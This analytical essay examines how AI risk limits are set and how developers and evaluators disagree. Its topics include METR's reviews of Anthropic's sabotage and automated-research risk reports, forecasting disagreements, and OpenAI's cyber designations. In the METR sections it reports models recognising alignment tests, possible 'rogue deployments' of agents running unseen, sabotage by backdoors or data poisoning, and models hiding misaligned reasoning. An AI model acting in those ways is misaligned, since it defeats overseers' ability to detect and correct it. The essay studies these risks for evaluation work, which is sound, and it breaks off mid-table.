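| γ | 10% growth | Immediate infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth justifies little risk when γ is 2 or more. At γ = 2, utility today is 6 and the ceiling is 7, so infinite consumption can raise utility by at most a sixth. Growth of 2% a year would provide half of that gain anyway. The gain from longer lives isn't capped this way, which is why halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk so much.

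Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ = 2 and immediate infinite consumption, a lower discount rate (the rate at which later benefits count for less) cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from about 30% to 91%, because many future people would live longer.

Economists can try to estimate γ from how people save and buy insurance, but a person's willingness to gamble with income is weak evidence about what risks a society may impose on everyone. Jones notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people would consider extinction worse. The model also implies that poorer people should accept more risk than richer ones, because extra consumption is worth more to them, so an average for the whole population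 would hide a conflict between the two groups.

His model is therefore more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for setting a limit, and two people could arrive at 35% and 5% without disagreeing about AI at all.

Jones's follow-up, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts instead from the dollar value of a life, which American policymakers put at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $86,000, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). If the risk is spread over twenty years, the calculation could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing it, depending on how well the spending works.

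### Where numerical limits come from

A developer can also set a separate limit for each kind of harm and then choose the most beneficial option that respects them all:

maximise benefit(x), subject to harmⱼ(x) ≤ Lⱼ for every harm j

A rule that sets limits on harms doesn't require a formula for converting deaths into dollars, and people with different reasons for a limit may still agree on it. But the rule ignores differences below a limit, so if the limit is 1 expected incident, it treats 0.1 the same as 0.9.

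In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) examine how other industries set risk thresholds and propose a framework for AI, without recommending a specific figure. They find three main ways regulators justify a threshold: looking at the risks people already accept, copying other industries, or weighing costs against benefits.

The risks people accept in daily life are a doubtful guide to which AI risks are acceptable. Drivers choose to drive and get the benefit themselves, but when an AI system helps attackers shut down a clinic, the patients may never have used that system.

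Copying existing limits seems to be the most common method. Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year, but their limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people range from a yearly probability of 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The most lenient of these comes from British rules on transporting dangerous substances and the strictest from Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels, so the different activities may explain some of the gap. Even so, a developer copying a limit could choose among figures that differ by a factor of 100,000.

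Limits can also include a special aversion to large accidents. The Dutch nuclear regulator caps the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people at 1 in 100,000 divided by N². The cap is therefore 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths. The expected number of deaths per year at the cap falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, so the rule is 100 times stricter about each expected death in the larger accident. A developer that only minimises expected deaths would give each expected death the same weight in both accidents.

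Koessler and colleagues think that AI may need a systematic analysis of costs and benefits because no other industry offers comparable benefits. Maritime regulators have tried this kind of analysis. They used airline revenue to represent the benefit of aviation, divided it by the number of deaths aviation causes, and applied that ratio to ships. Much of the benefit of a scientific discovery never becomes revenue, so the same method could seriously undervalue AI research. Analysts also have to decide how much weight to give the cost of safeguards, and whether wrongly blocking a safe system is as bad as wrongly releasing a dangerous one.

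The total risk a limit allows depends on its scope as well as its level. American launch regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket (debris, toxic gas and blast). They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, about the same total. If a developer set one limit for all cyberattacks but applied it separately to phishing, ransomware and espionage, the total risk allowed would triple.

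For now, Koessler and colleagues want companies to use risk limits mainly to help decide which capabilities should trigger safeguards, because risk estimates are still unreliable. They also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the limits, since other people bear much of the harm.

### What people say they would tolerate

A limit could also come from asking people directly. For *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between April and July 2026. Forty per cent thought there was at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2050. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, which published the survey, 61% of those who gave both a risk estimate and a level they considered acceptable put the risk at or above that level.

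The 61% can't serve as a limit. It would include both someone who estimates the risk at 10% and tolerates 5%, and someone who estimates it at 0.1% and tolerates 0.1%. A respondent could switch sides by changing a forecast without changing their values. The tolerance also applied to a particular benefit. The institute's announcement, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), describes it as the risk respondents would accept to keep pursuing American leadership in AI. They might accept more or less risk to cure cancer. The respondents were security experts, unlike most people exposed to the risk. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, funded the survey.

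Still, the answers are far above the limits in other industries. A 5% chance by 2050 is about 0.2% a year. That is roughly 2,000 times the most lenient limit for an event that kills 1,000 people, and this catastrophe would be at least 10,000 times larger. Anyone who thinks the risk is that high and still finds it acceptable must believe that AI's benefits are extraordinary or that slowing down would be dangerous too.

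### Whether every limit implies a price

Many people object to putting a price on such harms. If harms have prices, a large enough gain for some people can justify any harm to others, even without their consent. Prices based on what people would pay also depend on what they can afford. And analysts may end up counting only the part of a harm that already has a price. For example, Yu and colleagues make a rough estimate of what copyright violations by a chatbot would cost its provider. Their figures imply about 216 violations a year on a medium-sized platform, of which 0.2% lead to a legal claim, at an average cost of about $32,000 per claim, so the provider can expect to pay around $14,000 a year. That may be a reasonable estimate of liability, but it would be a poor estimate of the harm because it counts nothing for authors who never sue.

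The usual reply is that these decisions imply a price even when nobody states one. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they develop or release a system. Leaving prices unstated can also be wasteful. Suppose a regulator requires a safeguard that costs $50 million and prevents two deaths, but rejects one that costs $30 million and prevents three. Reversing both decisions would save another life and $20 million. If the deaths are alike in every way that matters, the original choices are hard to defend.

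But a limit reveals less about values than this reply suggests. Suppose the developer allows at most one expected incident and so chooses option B. Rejecting A implies that an incident is worth more than 6 units, while choosing B over withholding implies that it is worth less than 4. No single figure fits both choices. The developer may be inconsistent, or it may think that the second closure is worse than the first, perhaps because a neighbouring clinic can take in the patients from one closed clinic but not from two. If the first closure is worth 3 units and the second 8, for example, B is the best choice. Calculating these figures doesn't determine whether the limit is right, but it shows that anyone who defends the limit has to explain why the second closure is so much worse.

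## When institutions disagree about the same risk

Two institutions can accept the same limit and still disagree about whether a system stays below it, as the developer and the outside evaluator did in the release case. Someone who has to act on their judgements can average them, find out why they differ, or record them all and leave the disagreement open. Averaging is the quickest and gives a single number to compare with a threshold. But that number depends on the averaging formula, and it can hide that the institutions were answering different questions.

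### Two ways to average

Suppose the developer puts the probability that its system is dangerous at 0.1% and the evaluator puts it at 20%. The ordinary average is about 10%. Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). The odds here are about 0.001 and 0.25, so

pooled odds = √(0.001 × 0.25) ≈ 0.016

which is a probability of about 1.6%. In the earlier release decision, the developer should withhold the system if the probability of danger is above 10%. The ordinary average is 10.05%, so the developer withholds. With the other formula it releases, although nobody has changed their mind about anything.

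The ordinary average suits someone who thinks one of the two institutions is right but has no idea which. A 50% chance that the risk is 20% contributes 10 percentage points to the average, however sure the other institution is that the risk is tiny.

The geometric mean of the odds handles new evidence better than the ordinary average does. Suppose testers find something that is three times as likely in a dangerous system as in a safe one. The geometric mean gives 4.5% whether the institutions revise their estimates and then pool them, or pool them and then revise the result. The ordinary average gives 21.6% if they revise first and 25.1% if they pool first, even though the order shouldn't matter.

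However, the geometric mean gives a lot of influence to anyone who states an extreme probability, so a developer that wanted a low pooled figure could get one by stating a probability very close to zero. If the developer said 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the pooled figure would fall from 1.6% to 0.05%, while the ordinary average would hardly change.

Neither formula accounts for the institutions' evidence. Suppose both start at 5%, and each then makes an independent discovery that raises its estimate to 20%. Each discovery multiplies the odds by 4.75, so someone who knew about both would put the risk at about 54%. Any average of 20% and 20% is 20%, which is right only if both institutions had made the same discovery. So even someone who plans to average the estimates first has to find out what each institution knows.

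### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, the company's written arguments about the overall risk from its models. The reviews are an unusually detailed public account of how a developer and an outside evaluator differ.

The first dealt with *sabotage*, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic claimed in 2025 that this risk was "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It examined nine ways that sabotage might happen, such as planting backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of future models. It also made three general claims about Opus 4:

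- The model is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, even when someone asks it to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion and first claim, but only "mostly" agreed with the other two claims. METR thought that Opus 4 might misbehave or recognise an alignment test by something like instinct, without written reasoning that it would need to hide. Both possibilities weakened the evidence from Anthropic's tests, but METR still considered the risk low because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for concern.

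METR rated each claim separately for the quality of the analysis, the adequacy of the information and its own agreement. It called an issue "critical" only if it was likely to change the main conclusion, and found no critical issues. These separate ratings are more informative than a single verdict. For example, the reviewers thought that Opus 4 might manage hour-long software tasks with very expensive scaffolding, contrary to what Anthropic suggested. But they rated this issue as minor because such a system would still be far from capable of serious sabotage.

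METR saw a lot of material that the public did not, including the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and sample data from its alignment tests. But METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation went into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and it had interviewed only one employee by the time it published.

METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down misaligned reasoning, since a penalised model might learn to leave such reasoning out. Anthropic first replied that there had been only negligible pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's questions led Anthropic to a mistake that averaging the two institutions' estimates could not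 have uncovered.

An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of the final issues were new, so the drop doesn't show exactly how many Anthropic fixed. The reviewers ultimately agreed with Anthropic, but because they relied mostly on evidence it supplied, their agreement should raise an outsider's confidence less than a separate investigation with the same result would.

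In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* reached a similar verdict on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but was less satisfied with the argument. It worried that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment. It also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested that there might be more. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, which was evidence that Anthropic didn't have when it released the model.

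Anthropic responded with a revised version, which METR also reviewed. METR still recommends that readers use its review of the original. That seems sensible, because a review of the corrected version would be weaker evidence of how well Anthropic argues before anyone checks its work.

### Right conclusion, inadequate argument

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. In May, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

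The reviewers thought the survey had too few respondents, answer options that were too coarse, and questions whose framing made the answers hard to interpret. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters in a survey this small. Even if 15 out of 15 people say that a model can't replace a researcher, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar staff who would disagree is 18%. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up AI research substantially, and so add to the danger, well before it automated the research completely.

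Anthropic and METR both had evidence that readers did not. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's argument relied substantially on unpublished material, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic had shared some of this material with the reviewers during other projects.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests had since shown that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. Anthropic again replied with planned revisions, which METR assessed in a second review.

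A table of verdicts would show the two institutions agreeing all three times. But an argument that fails for Opus 4.6 could also fail for a later model, when there might be no other reassuring evidence. The rating of the argument is therefore more useful for assessing later models than the rating of the risk.

### METR's own assessments

An evaluator who only reviews a developer's argument is limited to the dangers the developer chose to discuss. METR, a nonprofit, made its own assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main conclusion was that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive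 to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

This is compatible with a "very low" risk of sabotage because the two statements are about different events. Suppose there is a 5% chance that agents start a minimal rogue deployment, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that such a deployment contributes to a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe by this route is then 1 in 20,000. One institution could report the 5% and the other the 1 in 20,000 without disagreeing.

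The next dispute was over how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic stated that the speedup was considerable but less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that the reviewers read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR used figures in the private version to calculate a factor of 1.97 from one indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

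In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But the reviewers thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes them as saying that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

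The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. In a separate assessment published the same day, METR's central judgement was that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The benchmark evidence gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other assumptions about task difficulty give factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

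Two institutions with the same data could also disagree about whether Anthropic has reached a factor of 2 if one measures the total pace and the other measures only AI's contribution. The assessment attributed roughly 80% of the increase in speed to AI and the rest to other causes. If the pace has doubled and the effects of these causes add together, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's August figure also described an earlier period than the October estimate.

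Outsiders can't easily check who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. But in its earlier report on four companies, METR said that redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it noted in the text. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the evaluators' list of what they saw, which includes training data, scores for unreleased models and about 15 staff interviews. The evaluators neither asked nor were allowed to try the unreleased models themselves.

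ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He wrote that many of the conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to determine by how much. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but he thought publishing the causes of the speedup would have revealed commercial secrets and shown other developers how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

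People within an institution can also disagree. Brinsa reports that most, but not all, of the evaluation team shared its estimate of "about twice as fast". Thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, as saying that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Her statement is firmer than the review's "plausible", though she was commenting on the later assessment. An institution that publishes one figure has usually pooled its staff's opinions, and it seldom explains how.

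### An experiment in explaining disagreement

METR and Anthropic mostly agreed about the size of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed about it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how they tried to work out together why they disagreed. The concerned group consisted of specialists in the field, while the sceptical group was mostly "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. The institute ran the project in April and May 2023, after an earlier tournament had revealed large disagreements between such groups.

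The participants spent dozens of hours reading, questioning experts and arguing with one another. They forecast the probability that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly drastic collapse.

| Group | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Neither the sceptics nor the concerned group moved much towards the other side, and many participants didn't attribute the changes in their views to the discussion. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because most participants could summarise the other side's best arguments. The groups differed less about the next few years than about the decades after 2030. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that extinction is rare, while the concerned group started from what has happened to other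 species when a more intelligent one arrived.

The groups' answers depended heavily on the question. When the institute asked about a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including a major fall in population or very low well-being, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. People who differ by a factor of more than 100 on one question can be close on another. A policymaker who saw only the first pair of numbers could easily conclude that the sceptics expect AI to turn out well.

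To find questions that might narrow the gap, the institute used two measures. The value of information was how much the answer would be expected to change someone's forecast. The *value of discrimination* was how much it would be expected to reduce the disagreement. A simple version of the second is

value of discrimination = |a − b| − [q × |a₁ − b₁| + (1 − q) × |a₀ − b₀|]

Here a and b are the two sides' current forecasts, a₁ and b₁ are their forecasts if the answer is yes, a₀ and b₀ are their forecasts if it is no, and q is the probability of a yes.

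Suppose the question is whether evaluators will find, by 2030, an AI system that can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. These figures are invented:

| | Forecast now | Chance of a yes | Forecast after a yes | Forecast after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 20% | 40% | 26% | 16% |
| Sceptic | 0.12% | 10% | 0.6% | 0.07% |

The concerned person expects the answer to move their estimate by 4.8 points on average, so it is very informative to them. But the gap between their estimate and the sceptic's, now 19.9 points, would shrink to 15.9 after a no and grow to 25.4 after a yes. It would grow because the concerned person would react more strongly to a yes than the sceptic would. The value of discrimination, or the expected narrowing of the gap, depends on q, the probability of a yes. It is 0.2 points with the concerned person's q of 40% and 3.0 with the sceptic's 10%.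 Each side mainly expects the other to change their mind, so an analyst has to state whose q the calculation uses.

One of the best questions the participants found was much like this one. The institute estimated that the answer to one of its top questions would close about 1 point of a gap of roughly 20. This suggests that a few years of evidence may not settle the matter, but the result comes from 22 people's predictions of what would change their minds, and those predictions may be wrong. The subtitle of the project's journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), describes it as exploring "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

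### When evaluators test the same system

Evaluators who run the same test can compare results directly. Measurement scientists use *repeatability* to mean how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a measurement under the same conditions within a short time. They use *reproducibility* to mean how closely results agree when different laboratories make the measurement with different staff and equipment.

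Suppose four institutions each give one AI system the same 100 intrusion tasks three times.

| Institution | Tasks solved | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39, 40, 41 | 40 | 1 |
| B | 46, 48, 50 | 48 | 4 |
| C | 31, 33, 35 | 33 | 4 |
| D | 42, 43, 44 | 43 | 1 |

The repeatability variance is the average of the four variances, or 2.5. The variance of the four means is 39.3, but a little of that comes from chance within each institution, so the variance between institutions is 39.3 − 2.5/3 = 38.5. The reproducibility variance adds the two sources:

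s_R² = s_L² + s_r² = 38.5 + 2.5 = 41

Here s_L² is the variance between laboratories and s_r² is the variance within them. The standard deviations are 1.6 tasks for repeatability and 6.4 for reproducibility. If the errors are roughly normal, then 95% of the time two runs at the same institution should differ by less than about 4 tasks, and two runs at different institutions by less than about 18.

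If the developer reports a score of 40 and an outside evaluator reports 50, the difference is well within the normal variation between these institutions, even though it is much larger than the variation between either one's own runs. It therefore gives no reason to suspect either of a mistake or of dishonesty. Four institutions are too few, however, to estimate the between-institution variance, s_L², well. A developer that reports only its own repeatability will make its score look about four times as precise as it is.

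Averaging the four means would still be a poor way to judge what a criminal could do. Institution B may have scored 48 because it wrote better tools. To find out, the institutions would have to exchange tools and rerun the test. If C's score rises to 48 with B's tools, the difference came from elicitation.

Government institutes have begun to test systems together through the international network whose evaluation advice appeared earlier. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its academic knowledge, its skill in several languages, and whether it invented facts that were not in a text it had to use. A second exercise, led by Singapore and Japan, tested two models' safeguards in ten languages. The safeguards tended to work slightly less well in other languages than in English, and people had to check the grades that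 language models gave the answers. A third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the work on cybersecurity.

These exercises help institutions agree on methods, but they were not designed to isolate reproducibility. In the language tests, participants mostly tested their own languages, so a lower score in one language could come from the model, the translation or the institution that graded the answers. To separate these causes, several institutions would have to test the same languages and grade one another's transcripts.

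### Putting disagreement on the record

Some disagreements will remain when a government has to decide, and a summary of the evidence can preserve them. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, mostly describes competing views in words instead of averaging them. It summarizes evidence for governments without recommending particular policies. For example, it reports that some experts consider catastrophic outcomes from loss of control implausible, while others take them seriously enough to want preparation now. It also says that progress in AI capabilities through 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically.

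Reporting that "some experts" hold a view avoids the false precision of a pooled number and keeps minority views from disappearing. It can also mislead, because "some experts" might be 5% of the field or half of it, and they might know a great deal about the question or very little. A reader can't calculate an expected loss from such a statement. A panel could keep the advantages and give more information by reporting how many members hold each view, what probability each would give, and which evidence each relies on. Anyone who needs an average could then calculate one and say which formula they used.

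### Evidence, definitions, values and incentives

A measure that suits one kind of dispute can be useless for another, so it helps to separate the sources of a disagreement in stages. In the earlier example, the developer's estimate was 0.1% and the evaluator's was 20%, a ratio of 200. Suppose the developer means the probability of a cyberattack that costs over $1 billion, while the evaluator means one that costs over $10 million. When the evaluator estimates the developer's quantity instead, the answer is 2%. The right measure of the disagreement due to definitions is how much the gap shrinks once both sides estimate the same thing, here from a factor of 200 to a factor of 20.

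They then exchange evidence. The developer reads the evaluator's transcripts and raises its figure to 0.5%, while the evaluator stays at 2%. The remaining fourfold difference comes from the models or starting assumptions each uses to interpret the evidence. If this difference affects the decision, they can look for a test with a high value of discrimination.

Two institutions may agree on the probability of a harm but, because their values differ, disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose a developer and an evaluator both estimate the probability at 1%, but the developer would accept up to 3% and the evaluator only 0.1%. More testing would waste money unless it could plausibly move the estimate below 0.1% or above 3%, where the two would agree. An assessor should report both limits alongside the estimate so that the decision-maker can see that the institutions differ about how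 much risk is acceptable.

Incentives are harder to measure because they can affect all the others. KSL reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it redacted the November assessment. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to protect its methods. METR has interests too. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for this work but uses access and computing credits that companies provide. An evaluator could be too gentle because losing a company's cooperation would mean losing much of its evidence, or too harsh because a reputation for finding problems could benefit it.

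One possible measure is how often each institution gives the more reassuring figure. Suppose a developer and an evaluator disagree about ten figures, and the developer's is the more reassuring in nine. If each were equally likely to give the more reassuring figure, the developer would do so nine or more times out of ten only about 1% of the time. Such a split would be good evidence of consistent bias, provided the ten figures didn't all depend on one assumption, but it wouldn't show which of the two was biased. To find that out, both would have to record forecasts of outcomes that can be checked within a year, such as the next model's score on a secret test, and compare them with what happened.

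## How developers report uncertainty

METR could challenge Anthropic in detail because it saw unpublished material. Everyone else has to rely on what developers publish, mainly risk reports, safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework sets out in advance which capabilities the developer considers dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. A system card reports the tests and safety findings for a particular model.

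No AI developer seems to have adopted a published taxonomy of uncertainty, such as the matrix by Walker and colleagues, or publicly responded to one. OpenAI and Anthropic organise their assessments by type of danger, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. They compare test results with a threshold, describe the remaining doubt in words, and sometimes add a margin. The reader has to work out whether the doubt comes from too little testing, a disputed model or something else.

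Researchers have, however, built a taxonomy from developers' own experience. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Uncertainties*, interviewed 17 developers who document generative AI models on open platforms such as Hugging Face. They sorted the developers' uncertainties into three groups:

- *Normative and epistemic*: whether the norms of responsible AI apply to openly shared models at all, and which properties of a model anyone can feasibly measure.
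- *Methodological*: whether existing benchmarks and impact assessments capture what a model can do and what harm it might cause.
- *Ecosystemic*: who should document a model that many people have modified.

Doubt about who should document a model can leave a risk unassessed, though it doesn't match any of the four kinds of uncertainty in the release case. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which some modified versions were 21 times as likely as the original model to produce toxic content. The original developer can't test versions that don't exist yet, and whoever makes one may assume that the original documentation covers it.

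### OpenAI's cyber designations

Wording matters most when it determines which safeguards apply. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In 2026, OpenAI's cybersecurity designations went from a precautionary High to a confirmed Critical in about seven months.

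| Date (2026) | Model | Cyber designation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High, as a precaution | Applied the safeguards for High |
| Mid-year | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Treated as High | Adapted safeguards to each model |
| August | Astra, before release | "Cannot rule out" Critical | Warned the public and paused some internal work |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Meets Critical | Isolated the model more strictly and encrypted saved copies |
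| November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Meets Critical | Refused more high-risk requests by default |

The precautionary designation comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026). "Treated as High" means that OpenAI applies the safeguards without claiming that the model has the capability. This lets OpenAI act before it has finished measuring, but a model with only a slight chance of being High gets the same label as one that clearly is. OpenAI was more specific when it explained why GPT-5.6 was not Critical. According to OpenAI, Sol and Terra could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits in its tests, but couldn't carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves. A critic can dispute that claim by showing that either model can carry out such an attack.

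In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that, based on test results and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* that the evaluations were still preliminary. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026) that the company paused internal Astra work that didn't meet its strengthened controls. As under the precautionary rule described earlier, doubt was enough to trigger action. But readers can't tell from "cannot rule out" whether OpenAI thought the probability of critical capabilities was 10% or 90%.

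About four weeks later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra announced that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI meant that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. One confirmed case doesn't show how often "cannot rule out" turns out to be right. OpenAI could find out by keeping the kind of record suggested earlier for confidence ratings.

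The evidence can be mixed even for a model that meets the threshold. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts in a test on recently disclosed browser vulnerabilities, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems in tests by the security firm Irregular. But no model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

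The model failed all 15 challenges, so the formula for clean runs gives a 95% upper bound of 18% on the share of similar targets it could break into. Even this bound assumes that the challenges are a random sample of such targets. The failures are therefore weak evidence that well-defended systems are safe, and OpenAI had good reason not to rely on them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) lists the tests that informed each threshold decision separately from "additional informational assessments". A reader who doubts one of the additional assessments therefore knows that the decision doesn't depend on it. To judge how close the decision was, the reader would also need to know what results would have changed it.

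### Anthropic's graded words

Anthropic relies more on words such as "low" and "unlikely". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recently disclosed incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

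Uncertainty can justify a higher risk rating because a small chance of a much larger risk can account for most of the average risk. Suppose the risk is probably 1 in 10,000 but could be 1 in 100. If new incidents raise the probability of the higher figure from 1% to 10%, the average rises from about 2 to about 11 in 10,000. A one-word rating such as "low" doesn't distinguish this uncertain risk from a well-understood risk of 11 in 10,000. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change avoids this problem by rating likelihood and confidence separately.

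The higher rating didn't stop the release. Anthropic did adopt a "wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1, but attributed this to the model's greater cyber skill. The margin determines how suspicious a request must look before a classifier, a program that screens requests, blocks it. It is not a gap between a test score and a threshold. With a wider margin, the classifier stops more attacks but also more harmless work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, describes a similar margin as temporary while the company works to reduce false alarms.

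Anthropic responded to doubt about biological weapons differently from how OpenAI responded to doubt about cyberattacks. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, and released Fable 5.1 with the biological safeguards it already used for Fable 5. OpenAI tightened its controls when it couldn't rule out the higher level for cyberattacks. Anthropic may have been more confident, but "some uncertainty" and "cannot rule out" could describe the same probability.

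Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured as a safety case with eight main claims about misalignment. One is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic hasn't noticed, is "very unlikely". It rests on four narrower claims about experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and the alignment tests. Each supports only a rating of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

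Whether four such claims add up to "very unlikely" depends on how they are related. Suppose an assessor starts at 50%, and that two of the lines of evidence would each lower this to 20% on their own, and the other two to 30%. If the four are independent, together they lower the probability to about 1%. If they all depend on the same assumption, they may lower it only to 20%, the same as the strongest one alone. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken more than one of these lines of evidence at once.

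By November, Anthropic had to judge whether Mythos 5.2 had reached the CB-2 threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes the results of an exercise in which specialists used the model for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days in the case of Opus 5.5. However, no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model hadn't reached CB-2. thezvi agrees, but he calls such judgements "a function of vibes" and asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. He rejects the company's separate judgement about AI research, citing METR's estimate of how much that research had sped up.

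### Which uncertainties developers report

The documents of OpenAI and Anthropic cover the four kinds of uncertainty very unevenly.

| Kind | Named | Measured | Often missing |
|---|---|---|---|
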